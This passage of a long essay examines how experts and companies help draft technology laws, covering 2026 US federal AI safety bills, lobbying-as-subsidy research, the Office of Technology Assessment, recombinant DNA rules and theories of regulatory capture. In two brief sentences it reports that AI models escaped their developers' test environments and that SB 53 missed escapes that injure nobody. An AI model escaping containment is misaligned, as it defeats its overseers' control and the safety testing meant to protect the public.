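Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by calling the preemption wording "not precise enough". The company told lawmakers it would rewrite that part, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic had offered its terms to legislators in private, and the safety groups could dispute the wording only because somebody leaked it to a journalist.

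### The December bills

Three stronger proposals followed within days of one another. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the 4 December issue of the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

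Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a September Reuters report that the majority leader, John Thune, was working on it with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The bill's text was not public, so the last row of the table shows reported terms.

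| Proposal | Regulator | Who tests | Power to block | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | CAISI, with new powers | Licensed private organisations | A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to stop release | Preempts laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New under secretary of commerce | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Temporary orders by the commerce secretary | Preempts state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
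| FRONTIER Act, revised | New office in the Commerce Department | Private organisations | Government could block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block release | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | New office in the Commerce Department | Private organisations | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
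| Senate talks, September | Still under discussion | In dispute | Government could block release; companies could go to court | Would override state AI laws |

The bills differ most in how much the government decides before anything goes wrong. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government would set no binding safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need a licence for each advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set standards and test models against them, and CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues called this bill the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

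None of the sponsors has said who supplied the text. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, that they were still taking advice from "experts and safety leaders". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, described four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers without naming them. One source for the Reuters report was a lobbyist taking part in the Senate talks, but Reuters did not identify the lobbyist's client.

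### Letters, endorsements and fellows

The outside document most clearly linked to a bill is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July. It asks the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development deliberately if necessary. The signatories later numbered more than 1,300 and included chief executives and chief scientists. Rep. Whitesides's office says that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the employees. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities address the same worry, but the announcement of its outline does not mention the employees.

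Safety groups wrote to the Senate on 16 September, while Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. The signers of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, were 20 organisations and five individuals. They included three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53 (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, signed, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They asked for three things:

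- binding safety standards set by the government;
- mandatory independent evaluations;
- a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

The SAFE AI Act has all three. Trahan's revision has no binding standards, but it dropped the preemption she accepted in June and July. The letter may have helped, though members had plenty of other reasons to change their minds. AI models had escaped from their developers' test environments in July, and in November the Democrats won control of both chambers, which reduced their need to trade preemption for Republican votes. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

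It is easier to find out who endorsed the federal AI safety bills than who wrote them. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced that the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had backed a bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) listed the Center for AI Safety, the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute and a technology trade association among the supporters of a bill he introduced in July on sharing information about AI threats. That bill is openly based on the cybersecurity information-sharing law of 2015.

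Outside organizations also fund some of the people who work in Congress. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and that some of them worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. That December it reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Fellows can explain the technology to members who have nobody else to ask, and can comment on drafts that lobbyists don't see. The sponsors did not mention fellows when they announced the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills, so any part fellows played in the 2026 texts is not public.

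### Two political funds

CNBC found that by the end of June, the two largest AI political funds had together raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates in the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway, both opponents of SB 1047, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework. Public First Action had raised $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic that it could use only for public education about AI policy. It has fought preemption, but its head, Brad Carson, who also leads ARI, accepts that preemption could follow a comprehensive federal law.

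The two funds fought over Bores, who lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had promoted a stricter version of the RAISE Act. The fund supported the weaker version that New York's governor negotiated. Most candidates whom either fund supported won their primaries, but many may have been likely to win anyway, and their victories are weak evidence of how they will vote.

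Nobody can yet connect these donations to a particular clause. They matter more as a warning to members deciding whether to sponsor a strict bill. Anthropic's gift also did not secure agreement on policy. The coalition that Carson's ARI joined in September asked for binding federal standards and stronger state laws, neither of which was in the draft Anthropic was showing to Congress.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

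On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. The plan went further than the bill his company had circulated in October, which would have required the government to win in court before stopping a model.

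David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, made a broader complaint in response to Amodei's posts about AI legislation. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he said that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote.

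The charge has some support. Anthropic privately wrote a bill and gave $20 million to one side's political organisation. Heads of rival laboratories had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, as one would expect if the leading companies saw an advantage in common rules. A licence or a compulsory wait could also make it harder for other companies to catch up.

The published bills differ from the usual case, in which large companies shift costs onto small ones. In the July FRONTIER Act, continuous outside assessment applied only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Few companies meet those thresholds besides the ones accused of wanting the rule. Schiff had praised independent monitors inside laboratories in September, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline 11 days before Amodei's essay. The main ideas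 therefore cannot have come from the essay, though Anthropic may have discussed them with members of Congress earlier. Many of the organisations asking for strict rules, such as Consumer Reports, have no AI model to protect.

Sacks's accusation would have been stronger against the October draft, in which Anthropic proposed the conditions under which the government could stop its products, made them hard to meet, and also asked Congress to override the states. Safety advocates accused Anthropic of weakening the law to serve itself, while Sacks accused it of strengthening the law for the same reason.

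## What do lawmakers learn from expert drafters?

Supporters of accepting outside drafts claim that legislators gain four benefits beyond the text itself: early warning of danger, definitions that fit the technology, speed, and rules that officials can revise as knowledge grows. Each claim has some support, but most of the benefits came with drawbacks.

The best evidence that lawmakers learn from expert drafters concerns early warning of risks. When Robert Pollack called Paul Berg in 1971 about putting genes from the monkey virus SV40 into gut bacteria, virologists had a specific reason to worry about the virus. Fredrickson recalls that manufacturers had grown the first polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, some of which carried SV40, and that a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many vaccinated people. Few legislators could have connected that history to Berg's experiment.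 In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters argues that by speaking up before anyone was hurt, scientists also made the public more confident that they would be candid later. He contrasts this with the reassurances people heard about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS.

Lay drafters most obviously need help with definitions. In 2004, Mendocino County, California, banned growing genetically modified organisms in a measure that called DNA "a complex protein". After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, bills in five states defined human cloning in words that seemed to cover identical twins but missed the technique that had produced Dolly. A specialist would have caught both mistakes immediately. But a law with accurate definitions can still be a bad law. Utah's drafters described certificates correctly, but their statute depended on a kind that hardly anyone wanted.

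Utah also shows the risk of legislating quickly. Its act was signed less than seven months after its drafters were debating who should pay for a stolen key, and before there was a market to learn from. The biologists moved just as fast, but they produced guidelines that NIH could loosen within a few years. Statutes are usually harder to change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, assuming that such substances were rare. Scientists soon learned that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts refused to allow exceptions for trivial risks, and Congress did not relax the rule until 1996.

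### Lobbying as a subsidy

These benefits explain why a legislator would want expert help, but not which experts she will hear from. Earlier research had found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. To explain this, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly aim to help these allies do more of what they already wanted to do, by giving them policy analysis, political intelligence and labour, rather than to change minds or buy votes.

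In the model, a legislator has limited effort, including her staff's time and knowledge. She divides it between one issue, such as AI safety, and everything else according to her priorities. The lobbyist increases the total effort available to her without changing those priorities.

How much an issue gains from a lobbyist's help depends on the form of the help. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist saves the office 10 hours by writing a speech that the member was going to give anyway, the office has the equivalent of 110 hours to divide in the same proportions as before, so AI gets only 11. If the lobbyist instead adds an hour of work for every hour the office spends on AI, AI gets 20 hours even if the office still spends only 10 of its own, and the staff have a reason to move more time to it from other subjects. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying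 usually resembles this second case, a matching grant. A draft bill certainly does, because it is useless until a member introduces it and her staff negotiate over it.

Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, who get more done with the same help. Lobbyists will mostly ignore opponents and the undecided. Groups with no campaign money will still get access to lawmakers, since they can offer research. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists try to persuade lawmakers when a public vote is close and some members care little about the issue, but they consider this uncommon.

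Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, tested the idea on a fight over federal clean air rules in 1997. They interviewed 15 lobbyists from both sides about their contacts with the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, then counted the arguments each member made to the Environmental Protection Agency in letters and hearings. Industry lobbyists contacted their allies more than three times as often as uncommitted members and almost six times as often as opponents. Health and environmental groups showed a similar pattern. Hall and Miler estimated that a sympathetic member made about one argument for the rules with no contact from those groups and almost four with 30 contacts. Industry's campaign contributions had no detectable effect.

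Hall and Miler found no statistical sign that lobbyists were simply picking members who would have been active anyway. They took most of their ratings of members' sympathies from files that one side had compiled before the lobbying began. Still, they studied only one rule, which was unusually prominent, and the contact figures are the lobbyists' own estimates.

California's records suggest that outside help is common beyond that case. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) examined the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were more likely to pass than otherwise similar bills. Legislators used fewer of them as they gained experience, which would make sense if sponsors make up for knowledge and staff that new members lack.

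Scott Wiener's work on SB 1047 fits the subsidy model well. He announced his aims in an intent bill before looking for organisations to supply the detail. The sponsors taught him a lot about how to regulate frontier models, but they had little reason to teach him the arguments against it. A subsidy makes legislators better informed about the policy they have chosen, but they need to hear from others to find out whether it is a mistake.

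### What Congress lost in 1995

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees relied for advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the likely effects of new technologies for two decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set its policies. OTA took requests from committee chairs, drew heavily on outside specialists, and laid out the choices without recommending one. It produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents. In its last full year it had a budget of $21.3 million ($33.4 million in 2019 prices) and a limit of 143 employees.

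Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took too long to produce reports for the pace of legislation, that some reports were biased, and that other agencies could do the same work. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, but never repealed the law that established it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out.

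The loss of OTA is easy to exaggerate. OTA existed throughout the fight over recombinant DNA, but its main report on applied genetics appeared in 1981, after the bills had died. It was more timely on encryption, publishing a long report on information security in 1994, during the Clipper dispute. Its absence probably mattered most in 2011, when the House committee considering SOPA heard from no network engineer. OTA could have given the whole committee the kind of official technical opinion that Representative Zoe Lofgren had to get from Sandia.

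GAO has taken over part of the job. It began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology office in 2019. GAO (2022) reported that the office had grown from 49 people to 129 in about three years. By March 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers. It also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, which may be more useful to someone working on a bill than a report that takes a year.

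GAO's science office, the replacement for OTA, is less secure than it looks. CSRL's *OTA*, a web page from an advocacy group that wants OTA restored, reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO in June 2025. Congress did not enact it. Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) reports that the committee proposed a 25% cut in May 2026, while a Senate draft released in November would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6%, to $860 million. The dispute is mostly about GAO's findings that the Trump administration broke budget laws and has little to do with technology, but cuts would still hurt the science office. GAO has also had no permanent head since 2025.

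In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an official advisory body, published a model bill. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science office into law for ten years. At the start of each Congress, the office would have to tell every member which emerging technologies it could analyse for them, and GAO would have to give the office's staff complete independence in research. The bill would authorise $13.4 million a year, about two-fifths of OTA's last full budget in 2019 dollars.

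### Four predictions and what happened

Without an office of their own to check expert claims, lawmakers have to judge a network partly by its record. In the four older cases, experts' predictions can be roughly compared with what happened. But four cases are a small sample, and they are famous because something dramatic happened, so they may not resemble the many routine bills on which experts also advise. In two of them, the policy that experts warned against never really took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have caused the harm they predicted.

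Biologists warned in 1974 that recombinant DNA might be dangerous. The most direct test of the danger took place at Fort Detrick in Maryland, in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice very easily. Their team inserted the virus's DNA into plasmids and into a virus that infects bacteria, used weakened strains of *E. coli* K-12 as hosts, and gave the recombinant material to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some of the material, notably molecules with two copies of the viral DNA end to end, could infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the ordinary virus. The team published these results in 1979. British researchers had already found that K-12 usually disappeared within days from the guts of volunteers who swallowed it.

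Some critics, including Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, correctly objected that the experiments, which tested one virus in weakened bacteria, had not assessed all the risks. Stronger evidence came after NIH relaxed the rules and laboratories everywhere took up the technique, which, as Walters puts it, "turned out not to pose unique dangers". So the first warning overstated the hazard, and the reassurance biologists offered from 1977 was right. The rules had slowed the correction, and Fredrickson writes that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

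A clear liability law did not create the market that Utah's drafters expected in certificates for signing contracts with strangers. Biddle, their critic, was right to doubt that anyone wanted this business, but the consumer losses he feared did not appear.

Cryptographers predicted that key escrow would be insecure. Their prediction has never been fully tested, because no government has run such a system on the scale they discussed. The partial evidence, from the flaw that Matt Blaze found in Clipper and from the Salt Typhoon breach, supports it.

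The engineers who opposed SOPA were right that users would evade filters by switching resolvers and that blocking can hit unrelated services. In October 2024, for example, Italy's anti-piracy system cut off part of Google Drive for several hours. The wider security damage they feared has not been obvious, and the conflict with DNSSEC remains untested in the United States.

### Where the experts went wrong

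The networks were generally better at judging how a technology fails than how people would respond to it. Cryptographers and network engineers were reliable about systems they had built or could take apart. But the biologists misjudged a technical danger, partly because it lay outside their specialty. Whether a gut bacterium with a new gene would survive and spread is a question for people who study infection, and Fredrickson notes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes or in how microbes live outside the laboratory.

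The drafters of SB 53 also missed one kind of technical failure, in which a model escapes but injures nobody. The text had been through so many negotiations, though, that the omission may not have been the experts' mistake.

Expert drafters have a worse record on markets, liability and public opinion. Utah's drafters wrote detailed rules for dividing losses that hardly ever occurred. The organisers of Asilomar confined the discussion to laboratory hazards and were then unprepared for the anger of city councils and senators who wanted a say. The sponsors of SB 1047 seem not to have foreseen the alarm over its perjury clause. The main exception is the engineers' forecast about evasion, which rested on a technical fact about resolvers.

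### Why a close network knows less than its numbers suggest

A letter with many expert signatures looks like strong evidence. How strong it is depends on whether the signers would make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, with variance *v*, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

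*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 20 experts have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, the group is equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent experts. Adding 80 more of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. Averaging cancels individual errors but not the error that all the experts share. If the 20 came from two unconnected groups of ten, with the same correlation inside each group, they would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent experts.

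Nobody has measured *r* for any of these networks, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But *r* could easily be high, because people who trained together and read one another's drafts tend to overlook the same things. Berg chose both the 1974 committee, which met without a plasmid specialist, and the guests at Asilomar.

The formula applies to judgments, and it matters much less when experts can demonstrate their point. Blaze found the Clipper flaw by himself, and anyone with the device could repeat his test. The 137 scientists who signed the Gordon Conference letter against Kennedy's bill in 1977 were mostly judging risk and regulation. A senator who counted their signatures would have overestimated how many independent opinions he had received.

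## When does expert help become capture?

Experts can give a legislator accurate advice and still steer a law towards their own interests. In 1977, biologists correctly told Congress that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was fairly safe, but they also wanted to avoid the federal inspectors Senator Kennedy proposed. Scholars disagree about how such steering works and how much evidence an accusation of capture needs.

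### Regulation as a purchase

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

Only government can compel people, and an industry may want it to use that power in four ways: to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Industries usually prefer protection to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Other voters seldom resist, since each of them loses only a little and learning about the policy takes effort. Stigler estimated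 that limits on oil imports cost at least $5 billion a year.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railway hauls were long, because trucks threatened the railways less on long hauls. His results on licensed occupations were weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A ProMarket essay published fifty years later praised the article but listed overclaiming first among its five main weaknesses.

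### What counts as proof

Stigler advised researchers to work out the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide:

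1. a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss give a letter from 1892 as an example of weak proof of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because in time it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. The congressional aide who spoke of "the Harvard bill" in 1978 was describing something that had happened, but that remark would not pass the test by itself either.

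Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. An industry can capture policy by weakening rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. As an example, they cite federal bank regulators who used preemption to free banks from state mortgage laws.

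The public interest is harder to define for a bill than for an agency's decision. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested judging policy by whether it had departed from enacted statutes, but this does not work if the experts helped write the statute. Carpenter and Moss mention two other standards, the repeated decisions of elected majorities and an economic estimate of costs and benefits, but do not choose between them. They concentrate on industries but accept that other groups could capture a rule, including activists who value safety more than the public does.

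### Capture without payment

Academics have few votes and little money to offer a politician, so Stigler's exchange explains their influence poorly. The law professor James Kwak proposed another mechanism, cultural capture, to explain why American regulators had so often sided with banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the lawsuit, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. But uniform rules might have made credit cheaper, so the regulator may have sincerely believed that the rule served the public.

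Kwak argues that officials' sincere beliefs depend partly on the people they deal with, in three ways:

- **Identity.** People trust those they see as members of their own group. In one experiment, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random.
- **Status.** People defer to those they admire, even on unrelated matters. Players in another experiment offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, although the organisers had in effect chosen the stars at random.
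- **Relationships.** People find it harder to act against someone they know. After a friendly meeting with US Treasury officials in 2009, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little."

Kwak expects these influences to matter most when an issue is technical and the experts have prestige, an admirable purpose and social ties to officials. That describes most of the networks in this history. Biologists in the 1970s had the same training as the NIH officials who wrote their rules, and Scott Wiener met AI researchers socially before he had a bill.

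The theory of cultural capture is plausible but very hard to test. The experiments behind it involved small stakes and mostly students, not regulators choosing a policy. Kwak wrote in a 2016 blog post, "I completely concede the identification problem", the problem being that regulators always have several possible reasons for a decision. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind, so a shared outlook counts only if a group deliberately cultivated it for private benefit and the public lost as a result. By that standard, a legislator who comes to agree with biologists after listening to them has not necessarily been captured.

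If cultural capture occurs, it may last longer than capture by money, because an official who admires a group may not notice why its arguments seem convincing, while one who sells a decision will accept a better offer. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Prominent officials criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy.

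### The universities' preemption clause

Harvard's campaign for preemption in the DNA bills is a good case for the full test because a regulated institution openly sought a particular clause.

People could reasonably disagree about what the public interest required. Cambridge's elected council had adopted rules somewhat stricter than NIH's, and a federal law could have overridden them. But Congress is elected too, and many of its members wanted uniform rules. Judged by its effects, the clause looks better in hindsight, because the research turned out to pose no unique dangers. Nobody could be sure of that in 1978, though, and it is fairer to judge the clause by what people could know then. A reasonable standard for the time would have been a national minimum that also bound companies and let towns go further if they had a health reason. H.R. 11192, the 1978 House bill that Harvard liked,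 came close to this. The standard would have been wrong if towns needed stricter rules to prevent accidents but could not prove the danger in advance.

Capture requires a shift in policy, and none happened here, because Congress passed no bill and Cambridge kept its ordinance. The House bill did regain its strong preemption clause after Harvard objected to a weaker one, but universities were not the only source of the idea. Park and Thacher reported that a committee of federal agencies had already insisted on preemption in March 1977. Its members included NIH, which funded the scientists, so the committee's support was less independent than it looks.

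Harvard drafted a bill and lobbied openly, but nobody has shown that its officials knew the clause would leave the public worse off. The officials did not speak for every scientist either. The biologist George Wald told Chira that some professors supported public checks on the research but kept quiet while administrators lobbied.

Critics suspected that money was the real motive. Park and Thacher report that General Electric already held three patents in 1977 and that Stanford and the University of California had applications pending. An official at the Commerce Department had proposed faster patents for recombinant DNA techniques, and Wall Street was inviting molecular biologists to give briefings. Wald said that some pioneers of the research sat on the boards of companies that hoped to use it, though Chira's article does not name them. Some company ties are well known. Herbert Boyer, who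 helped invent the technique, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard helped found Biogen in 1978.

Park and Thacher also report that Sidney Udenfriend, a member of NIH's advisory committee, headed a research institute owned by the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Udenfriend worried about what would follow "if we permit non-scientists to question our work in one area". This is good evidence that a man with company ties wanted to keep the public out, but his stated concern was the independence of scientists, not profit.

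None of this connects the patents or companies to the preemption clause. Harvard's quarrel with Cambridge began in 1976, before Biogen existed. Stanford geneticists also wanted preemption, but a local ban would have stopped their experiments whether or not the university held a patent. Drug companies did share the universities' interest in preemption. According to Park and Thacher, some companies and academics who had opposed legal controls came to support a national law because they wanted protection from towns like Cambridge. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be letters in which patent holders discussed the clause, or a finding that scientists with shares lobbied for it while comparable scientists without shares did not.

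The campaign was a well-documented attempt at influence, but it does not meet the test for capture. If Congress had passed H.R. 11192, the result would probably have been weak capture at most, because the law would also have bound private companies for the first time.

### The other cases

Utah's original limit on who could run a certification authority is the kind of barrier to competition that Stigler predicted. But its drafter gave a public reason for it, and legislators soon dropped it, so capture is possible but unproved.

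The charge of capture is weaker for encryption. Some of the cryptographers worked for technology companies, which gained from looser export controls, but the National Research Council's broader committee also recommended loosening them.

The closest match to capture is the 1999 bargain that let Network Solutions keep the .com registry. The government's White Paper had called for competition, so the bargain departed from a published standard. It mainly benefited Network Solutions, not the engineers, and it protected the public from a rival root. This looks like weak capture by a firm that the expert network had opposed.

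The accusations against advocacy groups and laboratories over AI safety laws have so far provided much clearer evidence that these groups acted to influence the laws than that the laws shifted away from the public interest.

### What copied bills show

Researchers know much more about copied text in state legislatures than about any of these cases. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, published a two-year investigation of model bills. Reporters collected more than 2,100 models from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. They compared these with nearly a million bills from the 50 states and Congress, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. The Center for Public Integrity's account of the method describes four steps:

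1. The program compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns".
2. It reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" matched "walking", and looked for shared strings of at least six words.
3. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words.
4. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

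The Online Journalism Awards' *Copy Paste Legislate* reports at least 10,000 copied bills, about 1% of those examined, of which more than 2,100 became law. Roughly another 10,000 bills scored below 80 but probably came from model legislation too. The Center also used a second program to search about 60,000 bills for common language and find models that nobody had identified.

The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew their bill came from a model bill, but 20 did not know its source or said they had written at least part of it. The sponsor of an asbestos bill in Colorado called a lawyer, Mark Behrens, as an expert witness without knowing that he was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. The bill would have made victims seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. Colorado rejected it, but 12 other states passed versions.

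That model came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write bills. Companies pay $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators pay $50. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC documents with a 1995 survey of legislators. States were more likely to enact ALEC's bills when conservatives were in power and when legislators spent less time on policy and had fewer resources. The bills' sponsors were more often conservative, junior and outside the policy leadership. ALEC makes no campaign contributions, so its influence resembles Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy more than Stigler's purchase.

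Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, found a similar pattern over two decades. Legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions introduced and passed more business-backed bills. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes a newer method that sorts pairs of passages into five classes. Its developers trained it on 4,721 hand-labelled pairs and on artificial examples, and hope it will connect bills that look different but come from the same policy idea, which the 2019 investigation could not do.

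A close match is good evidence that a bill's words came from a model bill, or that both came from an earlier text. It can support a claim that an outside group was involved, but it does not show why the legislator agreed or whether the public lost. Some copied bills, for example, made it easier for members of the military to vote. A low similarity score does not rule out influence, because a legislator can rewrite a borrowed idea. Effects need separate evidence, and scholars disagree about them. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin found that business-backed bills lowered top income tax rates and increased inequality, while Matt Grossmann argued on a Niskanen Center podcast that Republican gains in the states had limited practical results.

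### Why not exclude interested experts?

Legislators who refused help from anyone with a stake in a bill would lose much of the knowledge they need, because the people who know how a rule would work in practice are often the people it would bind. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 were asking for limits on their own field, and few outsiders could have written the warning. Kwak accepts that close relationships between officials and industry can help them share useful information. He cites research by McCarty suggesting that an agency may learn more from firms whose preferences are close to its own.

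This is a strong argument for listening to interested experts, but a weaker one for letting them settle the text among themselves. Members of the Cambridge citizens' board, who had no personal stake in DNA research, heard 75 hours of testimony from both sides and let the work continue under extra safeguards. Park and Thacker credit this partly to the presence of scientists who disagreed with Harvard and NIH. Legislators may struggle to find dissenters where almost every expert works for the same few companies.

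### Money, belief and common funding

Critics often combine three accusations that need different evidence. The simplest is that an expert has a financial interest in a clause. Patents, shares, contracts and job offers can show this, especially if the expert acquired them before taking a position. If the expert gives up the interest and keeps the same view, that is some evidence against a financial motive. Dan Hendrycks made this test possible for SB 1047 by promising to divest from his startup.

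Experts and legislators may also have agreed before they met. The legislators' earlier votes and statements would show this, as would support for the same policy from legislators who had no contact with the network. The experts' help can still matter, because they may choose the policy's details. Cultural capture is more plausible if a legislator's view changed after contact, no new evidence explains the change, and the experts had set out to win the legislator over socially.

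When grant records show that several groups depend on one donor, legislators should not count the groups' endorsements as fully independent. But the donor may have chosen the groups because it already agreed with them. Proving control would require further evidence, such as grant terms that demand a policy position, a change of position soon after a grant, or a donor's right to approve the text. ALEC comes closest to this kind of control. Companies pay most of its costs and vote on its model bills, and Hertel-Fernandez quotes a *New York Times* report, based on meeting minutes, that the companies sometimes blocked drafts most of the legislators preferred. Critics of SB 1047 documented grants to one of its sponsors, but not that kind of control over the bill.

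## Who gave the experts the authority to write the rules?

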